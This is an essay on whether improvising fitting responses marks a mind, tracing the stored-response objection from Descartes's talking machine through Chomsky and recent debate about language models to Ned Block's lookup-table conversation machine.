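# Creativity and improvisation as a criterion for mind, and the objection from stored responses

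## The argument, the objection and the terms they use

Some philosophers hold that a being with a mind must be able to respond fittingly to situations it has never met, rather than only return what others put into it. A person, unlike a gramophone, can usually give a sensible reply to a remark that nobody has made before. René Descartes used this difference in 1637 to tell people from talking machines. The standing objection is that a machine with a large enough stock of prepared responses would look the same as a person from outside.

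*Improvisation* here means composing a fitting response, without preparation, to a situation that the responder has not met before. This is an ordinary ability. Directing a stranger round a flooded road is improvisation, and so is most conversation. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, similarly describes creativity as an aspect of general intelligence that is grounded in memory, perception and conceptual thinking, and that everybody has to some degree.

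In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A being with a mind regularly meets situations for which nothing prepared it.
2. It responds to many of them fittingly.
3. A store of responses can return only what somebody put into it.
4. So a store has no fitting response to a situation that its makers left out.
5. So fitting responses to new situations are a mark of mind.

The simplest kind of store is a *lookup table*, which pairs each possible input with a ready-made output and only retrieves the match. Its outputs are *stored responses*, which existed in full before the input arrived. The alternative is *composition*, which builds an output from parts when the input arrives, whether or not the parts themselves were stored.

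The objection starts from step 4, which concerns only the situations that the makers left out. If they left none out, they would have an *exhaustive table*, with an entry for every input, or every history of inputs, that could occur within a set limit. Its responses would be as fitting as a person's because the makers chose them to fit, and an observer who saw only the responses could not tell the table from a person. Ned Block's imagined conversation machine is the best-known example.

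### A multiplication table and a rule

A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 has 144 entries. A pupil can read off 7 × 8 but not 13 × 12, because the table stops one row short. A pupil who knows how to break up a product can still split 13 into 10 and 3, take 10 × 12 = 120 and 3 × 12 = 36 from the table, and add them to get 156. The table doesn't contain 156, so the pupil composed that answer from two stored ones when the question came.

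The pupil may have worked out the rule from the 144 examples, in which case the answer shows *generalisation*, correct output on inputs that were not among the learner's examples. A classmate who can only recite the table is relying on *memorisation*.

An objector can respond with a bigger table. A 13 × 13 table has 169 entries, including 13 × 12. The questioner can then ask for 14 × 12, and if the numbers have no upper limit, the questioner can always find a product that a finite table lacks. But if both sides agree to use only whole numbers from 0 to 99, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible questions, and a table with 10,000 entries gives the same answers as the multiplication rule to all of them. Conversations are also limited, because people type at a finite speed and live for a finite time, so the objector expects a table to work for conversation too.

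The example also shows a gap between steps 4 and 5. A pocket calculator returns 156 by following a rule rather than looking it up in a stored table of products, yet hardly anybody thinks it has a mind. A correct answer to an unprepared question is a reason to think that the responder is more than a store of answers, but concluding that it thinks requires a further reason. The natural one is range, which the calculator lacks. It can do any number of sums that fit its display but cannot explain why anybody would want to multiply 13 by 12.

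### Three ways of going beyond the inputs

A responder can go "beyond its inputs" by combining old parts in a new way, by applying a known rule to an unseen case, or by forming a new concept. The argument looks stronger or weaker depending on which of these it requires.

David Hume argued in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that thought seems unbounded, but its creative power comes to no more than "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience supply. People imagine a golden mountain by combining the ideas of gold and a mountain, and a virtuous horse by uniting virtue, which they know from their own feelings, with the shape of a familiar animal. Even the idea of God, in Hume's account, comes from enlarging without limit the goodness and wisdom that people find in their own minds. He supported this by arguing that complex ideas, when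 analysed, always break down into simple ones copied from earlier experience, and that people who lack a sense lack the ideas that go with it, so that a blind man has no notion of colours.

If Hume is even roughly right, step 3 has to be about whole responses, because humans as well as gramophones would fail a test that required new ingredients. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made much the same point about people who complain that machines never do anything really new. He observed that nobody can be certain that their own original work did not simply grow from a seed that teaching had planted.

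Hume admitted one exception to his rule that simple ideas copy earlier impressions. If a man who has seen every shade of blue but one is shown the others in order from deepest to lightest, he will notice a gap, and Hume believed he could imagine the missing shade. Hume thought the case too unusual to bother with, but it looks less unusual when compared with the multiplication table. The man is continuing an order that the neighbouring shades have already fixed, which is closer to applying a rule to an unseen case than to joining two old ideas, such as gold and mountain.

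Boden's classification includes Hume's kind of creativity, which she calls *combinational*. It consists of unfamiliar combinations of familiar ideas, such as a physicist's comparison of an atom to the solar system. She adds a condition that Hume's list lacks. Combining ideas at random is like "shaking marbles in a bag", and people value the result only if some intelligible link connects the ideas. Kant had already remarked that there can be "original nonsense" (*Creativity*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023), and the argument includes the word "fitting" to exclude it.

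*Exploratory* creativity works within what Boden calls a conceptual space, a structured style of thinking such as chess, the sonnet or a branch of chemistry. The rules of the space permit many ideas that nobody has yet had. One of her examples is Dickens's description of Scrooge as a "squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", which relies on English grammar setting no limit on the number of adjectives before a noun. Working out 13 × 12 also counts, though it is a very uninteresting example. Spaces differ in size, which matters directly to the objection. Players have made every possible move in noughts and crosses countless times, so a modest store could hold the whole game. Chess is also finite, but the number of possible moves is astronomically large.

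Turing rejected the objection that, because the rules settled everything in advance, nothing in such a space is truly new. He called this a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone, because they assume that all the consequences of a fact spring into the mind together with the fact. The rules of arithmetic fix the value of 13 × 12, for example, but a pupil still has to work it out.

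*Transformational* creativity changes the space, so that ideas the old rules excluded become possible. Lobachevsky and others reached non-Euclidean geometry by dropping Euclid's fifth axiom, and Schoenberg reached atonal music by dropping the requirement of a home key. Of Boden's three kinds, this comes closest to producing a new concept, but the border is not sharp. Hume could reply that dropping an axiom is a case of "diminishing", and Dickens was recombining old words. A defender of the argument would still be unwise to demand transformation from every mind, because most people spend most days thinking without changing the rules of anything.

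Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative as well if nobody has had it before. She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is psychologically creative even though Shakespeare had it first. Boden allows that she would deserve less credit if an adult had been talking around the subject and dropping the key ideas into the conversation. How the individual arrived at the idea is what counts for a criterion of mind. An exhaustive table might well return a sentence that no one has ever spoken without having composed it, while a child who works out 13 × 12 has composed the answer even though millions of others have reached it.

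Resting the argument on improvisation rather than on creativity in the full sense avoids a possible circularity. Several philosophers, including Berys Gaut, hold that only an agent can produce something creative, since a beautiful and unique snowflake is not creative if nobody made it. On that definition, an investigator would have to know that an agent was present before calling the product creative, and so could not use its creativity as evidence of an agent.

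### What a criterion can establish

In the Turing test, a judge converses in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The machine does well if judges mistake it for the person often enough. Turing proposed the test in 1950 under the name "imitation game". He meant it to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he found too meaningless to discuss.

Turing called his game a criterion, a word with several uses. Every mind meets a *necessary* criterion, and only minds meet a *sufficient* one. A criterion can also be *evidence*, which makes a mind more likely but which other facts may outweigh. Turing did not think success in the game necessary, since he allowed that a machine might think very differently from a person and so play badly. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, reads him as offering a sufficient condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia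 of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* reads him as offering probabilistic support, partly because he forecast how often judges would go wrong.

If fitting responses to new situations are supposed to be logically sufficient for mind, a conceivable exhaustive table without a mind is enough to refute the claim, even if nobody could build it. The table is irrelevant to the claim that such responses are necessary for mind. A counterexample to that claim would be a mind that doesn't produce them, such as an intelligent creature that refuses to play games of pretence.

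On the evidential reading the objector needs more than a possibility. Suppose a judge is choosing between just two explanations of a fitting reply F, a mind and a store. By Bayes's rule,

odds after the reply = odds before × P(F given a mind) ÷ P(F given a store).

If a mind replies fittingly to nine questions in ten, and a table of stored replies covers one in a hundred of the questions the judge might ask, each fitting reply multiplies the odds in favour of a mind by 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90. Two independent fitting replies multiply them by 8,100. If the table is exhaustive, the divisor is 1 and the factor drops to 0.9, so a fitting reply counts very slightly in favour of the table, since people sometimes answer badly. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute depends on how likely the judge's question was to be in the table already.

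Hume described the everyday version of this inference. Someone who hears an articulate voice and rational discourse in the dark is sure that a person is there, because talk is an effect of "the human make and fabric". This reasoning from an effect to its usual cause works well as long as only people talk.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it produces text piece by piece. According to *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026), some people believe that language models have passed the Turing test and infer that they show signs of thinking, some accept that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and some deny that they have passed. Proudfoot took the third position in 2024, arguing that no reported test had kept to Turing's conditions. People who take the second position must base their denial of intelligence on something other than the conversation.

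### Behaviour, process and consciousness

The usual approach is to look at the process behind the behaviour. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds the witness answers 105621, but the correct answer is 105721. The error looks like the result of adding column by column and forgetting to carry from the tens to the hundreds, but a table could also produce it by storing the wrong answer with an instruction to wait thirty seconds. Turing remarked that a machine playing the game would introduce mistakes on purpose.

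People ordinarily use follow-up questions to find out what process produced a piece of behaviour. Turing compared his game to the *viva voce*, the oral examination that shows whether a candidate understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks a sonnet-writer whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The witness says that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. A recording of a sonnet, switched on at the right moment, could not answer such questions, but an exhaustive table of responses could, because it also includes replies to the follow-ups.

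Philosophers also dispute whether the process behind a response should matter at all. On the behaviourist view, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks, so the table thinks if it talks well enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* describes philosophical behaviourism as long rejected, though its successor, functionalism, still ties mental states to inputs and outputs. Ryle, an Oxford philosopher whom many regard as a behaviourist, distinguished skill from mere habit. In *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017) argue that he meant a difference of category, which would imply that no amount of drilled habit constitutes skill.

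The argument from improvisation concerns intelligence, meaning the ability to understand a situation and work out what suits it, rather than consciousness. Geoffrey Jefferson, whose 1949 lecture Turing quotes, would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard leaves each person unable to know that anyone else thinks. He granted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that anyone must solve the mystery before judging whether a machine can do well in the imitation game. A newborn baby may feel a great deal without improvising at all. The five steps leave open whether anything could improvise across the whole range of human conversation without feeling anything.

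## Descartes's talking machine

René Descartes believed that animal and human bodies were machines of the same general kind as clocks, though far better made. In Part V of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he claimed that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey. But he thought two tests, one of speech and one of action, would always expose a machine in human shape.

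### The language test and the action test

In Massey's translation, given in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*, Descartes imagines a machine that asks people what they want to say to it when they touch it in one place, and cries out that they are hurting it when they touch it in another. Each utterance is a stored response, and the machine amounts to a lookup table with two entries. But he could not conceive of a machine that arranged its words variously enough to "respond to the meaning of all that might be said" in its presence. He added that even the most stupid people can do this, so passing the language test requires only the improvisation of ordinary conversation, not eloquence.

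The action test concerns everything else people do. Descartes allowed that machines might do many things as well as people or better, but he expected them to fail at others, which would show that they acted "solely through the disposition of their organs" and without understanding. A disposition is a physical arrangement, such as a spring set to raise an arm. Reason, he wrote, is "a universal instrument which is of service in all situations", while organs need a particular disposition for each action. He concluded that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to contain enough dispositions to act in every situation of life as reason makes people act.

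For the same reason, Descartes did not count excellence at a single task as evidence of a mind. A clock made of wheels and springs measures time more exactly than any person, and some animals outdo people at certain tasks but show no intelligence in others. Descartes argued that if excelling at one task proved the presence of mind, these animals would have more mind than people and would do better at everything. By the same argument, a pocket calculator's skill at arithmetic does not show that it has a mind.

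### A stock of responses, rejected on grounds of number

Descartes's action test already deals with a version of the objection from stored responses, though the objection is usually presented as something he overlooked. Suppose a builder adds a new part to the machine for each situation that defeats it. Descartes's answer is that the builder will never finish, because life contains too many different situations and each needs its own part. He gave no figures, but much later writers worked out how many entries a table for conversation would need.

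"Morally" in "morally impossible" refers to a degree of certainty, not to ethics. Writers of the period called something morally certain if it was certain enough to act on. Descartes illustrated this in his *Principles of Philosophy* (1644) with a letter in code. A reader guesses that each letter stands for the next one in the alphabet, tries it, and gets sensible Latin. The writer might have meant something else and the Latin might be a coincidence, but nobody would take that seriously. Descartes added that what is morally certain may still be uncertain in relation to the absolute power of God. Applied to the talking machine, this means that an all-powerful builder might build a machine with a separate part for every situation in life, and Descartes claims only that nobody will ever meet one.

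An exhaustive table of responses that is merely conceivable therefore doesn't refute Descartes's action test. He holds that a machine relying on stored responses has a negligible chance of acting appropriately in every situation in life, and his argument doesn't require that chance to be zero. It does depend on how many situations there are and how much a builder can fit into a machine, neither of which he could measure in 1637. He words the language test more strongly, saying that one "cannot conceive" of a machine that passes. But the only reason he gives is the number of dispositions a machine would need, which supports only practical impossibility.

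I think the weak point in Descartes's argument is the premise that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each action. In the 1640s Blaise Pascal built an adding machine that gave correct totals for sums he hadn't set up in advance, so one arrangement produced many answers. In 1937 Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation, given a description of the steps, which makes it a universal instrument of a kind. Descartes could still ask where a description of the steps for handling the whole of life would come from, since universality in computing doesn't supply one. Even so, his argument from number works only against machines that store their responses, and leaves open whether a machine could compose them.

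### Magpies, strangers and a mechanical flute player

Descartes made the language test more precise in a letter to the Marquess of Newcastle of 23 November 1646. He counted signs as well as words, because deaf people use signs as others use speech. The signs had to be relevant, which ruled out parrots but not mad people, whose talk keeps to a topic even when it doesn't follow reason. They also had to express no passion, meaning a feeling such as joy, sadness or hope, a condition he added to rule out whatever training can teach an animal. His example is a magpie that has learned to say good-day to its mistress when it sees her coming, because she has always given it a titbit for doing so. The greeting fits the occasion, but it is a single response to one situation, prompted by the hope of food.

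Descartes was more cautious in a 1649 letter to Henry More, an English philosopher who objected strongly to the idea that animals are machines. He wrote that nobody could prove that animals think or that they don't, because the human mind cannot reach into their hearts. He still considered speech the one certain sign of thought hidden in a body. So he took fitting speech as enough to establish a mind in practice, and its absence as much weaker evidence against one. In the *Discourse* he had gone further and said that the uneven performance of animals proves they have no mind at all. That seems too quick to me, because people are uneven as well, and a creature might think well about the few things that matter to it.

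Géraud de Cordemoy, a French follower of Descartes, applied Descartes's test to the people around him in 1668 and asked how he could know that they had minds. *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (Carchidi, 2024) quotes his conditions. The signs that their bodies make must have no connection with the state those bodies are in. The signs must also agree with the ones he makes himself, and give him new ideas that bear on what he already had in mind. Lastly, there must be "a great sequel between their signes and mine", so that the conversation is coherent. If these conditions are met, Cordemoy says, it would be unreasonable not to believe that the people are like him.

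The condition about sequel makes a store of replies much harder to build. "The other one, please" can be a sensible reply or nonsense, depending on what the speakers said a minute earlier. Listeners would soon detect a machine with only one reply for each remark, so the builder would need an entry for every possible history of remarks. Cordemoy's condition about new ideas is easier to meet, because the builder can store ideas that are new to the listener.

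The physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie replied to Descartes in *Machine Man* (1747). He accepted that animals are machines and said the same of people. He thought that language came from training and a better-organised brain, and that an ape might learn it if taught by the methods Johann Conrad Amman had developed for deaf pupils. He also pointed to Jacques de Vaucanson, who had exhibited a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck in Paris in the late 1730s. La Mettrie wrote that a mechanical talker would take still more skill, but that nobody could call it impossible any longer.

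La Mettrie's reply is weak as engineering. Vaucanson's flute player, which performed a fixed set of tunes from a pinned cylinder, is exactly the sort of machine that the action test describes, and more skill of the same sort would only have produced more tunes. La Mettrie did not explain how a talking machine would find a fitting answer to a remark its maker had not foreseen. His claim that people are machines is a bigger problem for Descartes. Descartes reasons that people respond fittingly to everything, that no machine could, and that people are therefore more than machines. La Mettrie can reply that people are machines and respond fittingly, so some machines can. Each needs a separate reason for his starting premise. Descartes's reason was that he could not see how any mechanism would respond fittingly to everything, and his argument weakened once people had described mechanisms that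 could do part of this.

### What a finite set of rules can do

The linguist Noam Chomsky revived the language test in the 1960s, most fully in *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966). He called what Descartes had noticed the *creative aspect of language use*. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) describes ordinary speech as "innovative without bounds, appropriate to circumstances but not caused by them". He regards Descartes's division of mind from matter as respectable science that turned out to be wrong. Descartes thought that everything in nature worked by contact between parts, found something that seemed not to, and proposed a second substance to explain it. Newton then showed that gravity acts without contact. Chomsky concludes that Newton refuted the mechanical view of matter and left the mind unaffected.

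Chomsky had a tool that Descartes lacked, the mathematical theory of computation, which explains how a finite device can have an unlimited output. Two rules are enough to show the principle:

1. "It is raining" is a sentence.
2. A name, followed by "says that" and any sentence, is also a sentence.

With the names Ann, Bob and Cy, these rules give one sentence with no reports, 3 with one report ("Bob says that it is raining"), 9 with two, and 3ⁿ with n, which comes to 59,049 with ten. There is no longest sentence, because a speaker can always put another report in front. No finite store could hold all the sentences, but a very simple machine could print them one after another for as long as it had paper. So producing endlessly many sentences doesn't require a separate arrangement for each. Chomsky has compared a full grammar to a scientific theory, which also covers more than the observations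 it is based on.

The rules don't determine when to say any of these things, such as whether somebody at dinner should report Bob's opinion of the weather or ask for the salt. Chomsky and the linguists who followed him therefore divided Descartes's problem, studying the system of rules that makes unlimited speech possible and setting aside the question of how people use it. On that question, Chomsky wrote that we are "as far today as Descartes was three centuries ago" from an explanation, and he suspects that human beings may never find one. He reasons that every organism has limits; rats, for example, cannot learn to run a maze based on prime numbers. That is a good reason to expect that some problems are beyond people, but it doesn't show that this is one of them.

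Carchidi stresses that speech must be unbounded, free from control by stimuli, and appropriate all at once. A program that strings words together at random meets the first two conditions, but hardly anything it produces is appropriate. The magpie's greeting is appropriate, but it is neither unbounded nor free from control by stimuli. Carchidi also grants that much everyday speech consists of stock phrases. The criterion is therefore about what a speaker is able to do, so people who say "good morning" to their neighbours every day can still meet it.

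### Can anybody observe freedom from stimuli?

Other speakers can judge whether speech is appropriate and can at least sample its unboundedness, but its freedom from stimuli is much harder to check. Chomsky's case for that freedom goes back to his 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, a book in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner tried to explain speech by stimuli in the speaker's surroundings. In Skinner's theory, someone who looks at a red chair and says "red" is responding to its redness, and if she says "chair", she is responding to its other properties. But the theorist can't name the stimulus until she speaks. Chomsky objected that such a theory predicts nothing and that it moves the stimuli from the outside world into the speaker.

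This is a convincing criticism of Skinner, because it shows that nobody can predict speech from the surroundings alone. But it doesn't show that speech is uncaused, because the rest of the cause may lie in the speaker's memory, her mood, or what she was about to do next. Carchidi discusses this reply in a later paper, *Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled*. He compares the view behind it to thinking of speech as leaves blowing in the wind, with causes too tangled to trace. He answers that pointing to complexity inside the speaker doesn't explain why her words fit the situation, and that a cause we can name only afterwards explains very little. I agree that current explanations are poor. But the lack of a known cause is weak evidence that there is none, and Carchidi accepts that science might one day explain ordinary language use.

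To observe freedom from stimuli directly, an investigator would have to put a speaker in the same situation twice, in the same internal state, and see whether she said the same thing. This is impossible in practice, because she would remember the first occasion. The result would also settle very little, since different remarks could come from random brain activity rather than freedom, and she might freely choose the same remark twice because it was the most suitable.

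People can observe that a speaker's remarks vary a great deal while her surroundings hardly change, that she talks about absent things, and that she sometimes changes the subject or says nothing. A builder could write all of this into an exhaustive table of responses, yet the table's outputs would depend entirely on the history of inputs, so they would not be free of stimuli at all. Freedom from stimuli may well belong in a correct description of minds, but observers cannot use outward signs of it to detect them.

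### Whether language models show the creative aspect

In a 2024 paper, Carchidi denies that language models use language in Descartes's sense or help to explain creative language use in people. He develops this view in a later paper by distinguishing *productivity*, the power to form new structures from given elements, from *creativity*, the use of that power in ways that are appropriate but not controlled by any stimulus. He argues that a language model produces an output only when it receives an input, so its output is a function of its input. Its replies have become more appropriate because developers adjusted them until people found them useful, which he calls "functional appropriateness". He considers even an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős to be a remarkable feat of productivity but no evidence of creativity.

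Carchidi says the same of agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions. His example is Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026. The agents wrote more than 120,000 posts within days, and some of them discussed founding a religion. But people had to register the agents and direct them to post, and a timed signal called the "heartbeat" regularly prompted them to take part. He concludes that their behaviour traces back to identifiable inputs.

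I don't think he holds people and models to the same standard here. Knowing that a model has received a prompt lets an observer predict that it will reply, but not what it will say. The same is true of a person asked for directions. Chomsky's complaint against Skinner was about what speakers say, and someone who has read only the prompt usually can't predict a model's exact words either. One real difference is that engineers can rerun a model from the same starting point, with any random choices held fixed, and get much the same output. That is good evidence that the model's output has causes, but nobody can run the same test on a person, so the comparison is incomplete. People also start conversations without a prompt, which an idle chatbot doesn't do, although no living person is ever without input if hunger, noise and memories count.

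The opposite view appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* on 1 July 2026. Sripada, McInnerney and Lewis (2026), in *Large language models illuminate the mechanistic underpinnings*, claim that language models are the first workable scientific models of the creative aspect of language use. They were commenting on Futrell and Mahowald's *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (2026), which is mainly about grammar. Sripada and colleagues propose four mechanisms:

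- A model represents millions of *features*, or properties of a text, so it can register very fine differences of meaning and context.
- *Attention* gives more weight to the parts of the context that matter for what comes next.
- The model generates text one piece at a time, which lets it build sentences that nobody has written before.
- *Reinforcement learning*, or training by feedback on the model's own outputs, steers it towards replies that suit the situation.

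The piece-by-piece generation has a simple mathematical form. If w₁ to wₙ are successive pieces of text, the model assigns the whole sequence the probability

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one piece given everything before it, so the model never needs a list of complete sentences. It composes its sentences, although how much of the result repeats the training text has to be measured. Sripada and colleagues think the ability appears only at great scale, and that older dialogue systems failed because their makers built them with far fewer features and tailored them to narrow subjects. They admit that models often have trouble with irony and indirect requests, though the study they cite is from 2023. They also admit that the most capable models learn from text on the scale of the internet.

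All four mechanisms help to explain how a model's replies can be new and fitting. None of them involves freedom from stimuli, and attention makes each word depend more closely on the context. So if Chomsky's definition is right, Sripada and colleagues have models of two of his three features but have said almost nothing about the one he considers most mysterious. Descartes's own language test is easier to pass, because his wording only requires a speaker to respond to the meaning of whatever people say. In their response to the commentaries, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald observe that people can now have long, fluent and coherent conversations with the best models. That is at least very close to what Descartes thought no machine would ever do.

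Others in the exchange were less impressed. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic. Futrell and Mahowald reply that a probabilistic system can still build sentences with a hierarchical structure. This disagreement is about grammar, the half of Descartes's problem that Chomsky considered open to science. On the other half, Futrell and Mahowald share the optimism of Sripada and colleagues. Many models now take in images as well as text, so researchers could study how a speaker chooses what to say given what it sees. Carchidi would presumably object that an utterance that depends on the scene in this way is just another output controlled by a stimulus. But he would then need to show that human remarks about a scene do not depend in the same way on the scene and the speaker's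 own state.

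## Block's conversation machine

Descartes thought that nobody could build a machine with a separate response for every situation in life. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the American philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with a response for every situation that could arise in an hour of typed conversation, and concluded that it would not be intelligent. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (Shieber 2015) calls the worry about memorised answers the best argument against judging intelligence by behaviour.

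The idea predates 1981. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), traces it to a 1956 volume edited by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Shannon and McCarthy remarked that a machine could in principle satisfy Turing's definition of thinking by looking up each response in a complete dictionary, which isn't what people usually mean by thinking. They concluded that a definition of thinking must involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses", but they didn't develop the point.

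### The definition under attack

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, so a slow thinker has it as much as a quick one. He wanted to refute the most defensible form of behaviourism about intelligence, and he had to construct that form first.

The crudest version defines intelligence as passing the Turing test. This treats the judges as infallible, although a prejudiced judge might reject a thinking machine for its odd style and a gullible one might accept a very simple program. Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He assumes for the sake of argument that someone can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence, though he doubts it. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, because a paralysed person, or an intelligent one pretending to be stupid, has that capacity without using it. Conversational intelligence then becomes the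 capacity to produce "a sensible sequence of verbal responses" to any sequence of remarks.

Like Descartes's language test, this definition covers all the remarks that the other party might have made but never did.

Older objections to behaviourism don't refute this definition if its defender claims only that the capacity is sufficient for intelligence. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and an actor can writhe without feeling any. But pretending to be intelligent through every possible conversation seems to require intelligence. To refute the definition, Block therefore had to describe something that could keep up the pretence without having a mind.

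### How the machine works

The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, so Block can imagine a large and clever team listing every conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible. He calls these "sensible strings". Even a nonsensical reply counts as sensible if the judge has said "Let's see you talk nonsense". To keep the replies convincing, the team imitate a single personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

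The machine uses the list as follows:

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, B and C in that order, picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence.
5. The two continue in this way until the hour is over.

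Because the machine matches the whole conversation so far, its replies follow from what both parties said earlier. This satisfies Cordemoy's demand for a "sequel" between one speaker's signs and the other's.

Block also describes a version in which the team write just one reply to each possible remark and arrange the remarks and replies in a branching tree. Suppose, for example, that the conversation has three turns and the judge can make only two remarks at each. He can open by asking whether Bertha has any pets or whether she likes music. The stored replies are that she has a cat called Admiral and that she likes only hymns.

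If the judge chose pets, he can ask the cat's age and learn that Admiral is eleven and bites, or say that he prefers dogs and learn that he and Admiral wouldn't get on. If he asks "What was his name again?" at the third turn, the stored reply on both branches is "Admiral". On the music branch, the stored reply to the same question is "Whose name? We were talking about hymns." The machine seems to remember the cat, but it only keeps track of its position in the tree.

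This tree contains 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 stored replies, and any one judge sees three of them. A list of the eight complete conversations, with three replies in each, would contain 24 because it repeats the earlier replies. Storing the replies as a tree therefore saves space, but it doesn't make the machine more intelligent.

McDermott adds details that the trick would need in practice. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the team must store a time with each character. The test must have a time limit, fixed in advance. And the judges mustn't compare notes, or they may notice that the same remarks always get the same replies.

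### Whose intelligence is it?

Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If he is right, the ability to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies. He calls this conclusion *psychologism*.

Psychologism allows for intelligent beings whose minds don't work like human minds. Block imagines that people have traded, argued and watched films with Martians for years before discovering that Martian minds work quite differently. That discovery would be no reason to decide that the Martians had been unintelligent. His conclusion excludes only certain ways of producing replies, such as searching a list.

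Block compares the machine with a two-way radio. Sensible replies come out of a radio too, but only because a person at the other end hears the questions and answers them, so the radio itself has no capacity to reply. The machine does have that capacity, because nothing the judge types reaches the people who thought of the replies, who may have finished work years earlier. The machine, unlike the radio, is therefore a counterexample to the definition.

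The machine does not improvise, because every reply was written before the conversation began. Even the version that picks strings at random only selects from finished replies. If anyone improvised, it was the programming team. A programmer who imagines a judge who prefers dogs still has to work out what Bertha would say to him. A real judge who inferred that somebody had composed the replies to fit the conversation would be right, but he would be mistaken about who had done it and when.

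Block extends the example from conversation to behaviour in general, so it also applies to Descartes's action test. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of pictures exist at a given resolution, so only a finite number of sequences can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle list every sequence and store a movement for each. A robot with this list could act as sensibly as a person in every situation, but Block would call it no more intelligent than the conversation machine.

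### The objections that Block answers

Programmers design every computer program, so a critic might complain that Block's verdict would apply to any machine. Block replies that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, as children do, whatever part their parents played in producing it. But if the string-searching machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that conversation, so the credit belongs to that programmer. This is a good reply because it depends on the difference between storing answers and composing them, which applies to people as well as machines.

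Another complaint is that Block has simply given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He answers with the story of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, a method he found in a comic book. People who learn this stop admiring his chess, so the ordinary notion of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that the story was true.)

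Block isn't sure what he would say if human beings turned out to work like the machine, but he compares the question to asking an atheist "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist can remain one while admitting that God would exist in that case. Block also finds it absurd to suppose that somebody long ago recorded his arguments and the reader's objections to them, and put both in the reader's brain.

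The table would also be far too big to build. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, so the machine only has to be conceivable. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing never offered a definition and needed only the claim that, in the actual world, machines that do well in his game think. Shieber states his answer to Block in the title of a paper, "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

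Some critics would drop the time limit, since a finite table must run out eventually. Block points out that people die, so none of them could pass a test that lasted five hundred years. Critics can answer that people could continue for ever if they had unlimited memory and never grew tired, just as someone who can multiply could in principle handle numbers of any size. Block accepts that this may well be a real difference between people and the machine. But to describe it, critics have to refer to memory, motivation and the mechanisms of language, which a behaviourist isn't allowed to do.

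Daniel Dennett proposed a more careful definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion of search. Block answers that a condition on the method is already a concession to psychologism. He also thinks the condition is too permissive. A computer could meet it by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body to work out what you would type. It would compose each reply after the question arrived, with no stored replies, yet Block doubts that it would be thinking about the question at all. He admits that he hasn't finished the argument for this.

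### Ben-Yami on the machine's behaviour

In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the fault lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in its inner processes, and that the example even supports some version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that there may be "chaos inside" as far as psychology is concerned. He compares the machine's answers to a poetic dialogue in which somebody whispers the lines.

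This makes sense if behaviour includes more than the words produced, though it seems odd at first because the replies are sensible by stipulation. A man who makes up a compliment and a man who repeats one that a friend has whispered to him may say exactly the same words. Anyone who notices the friend can tell the difference without knowing anything about either man's brain. Similarly, someone who found out that a team wrote all the machine's replies in advance could conclude that the machine was never really talking to the judge.

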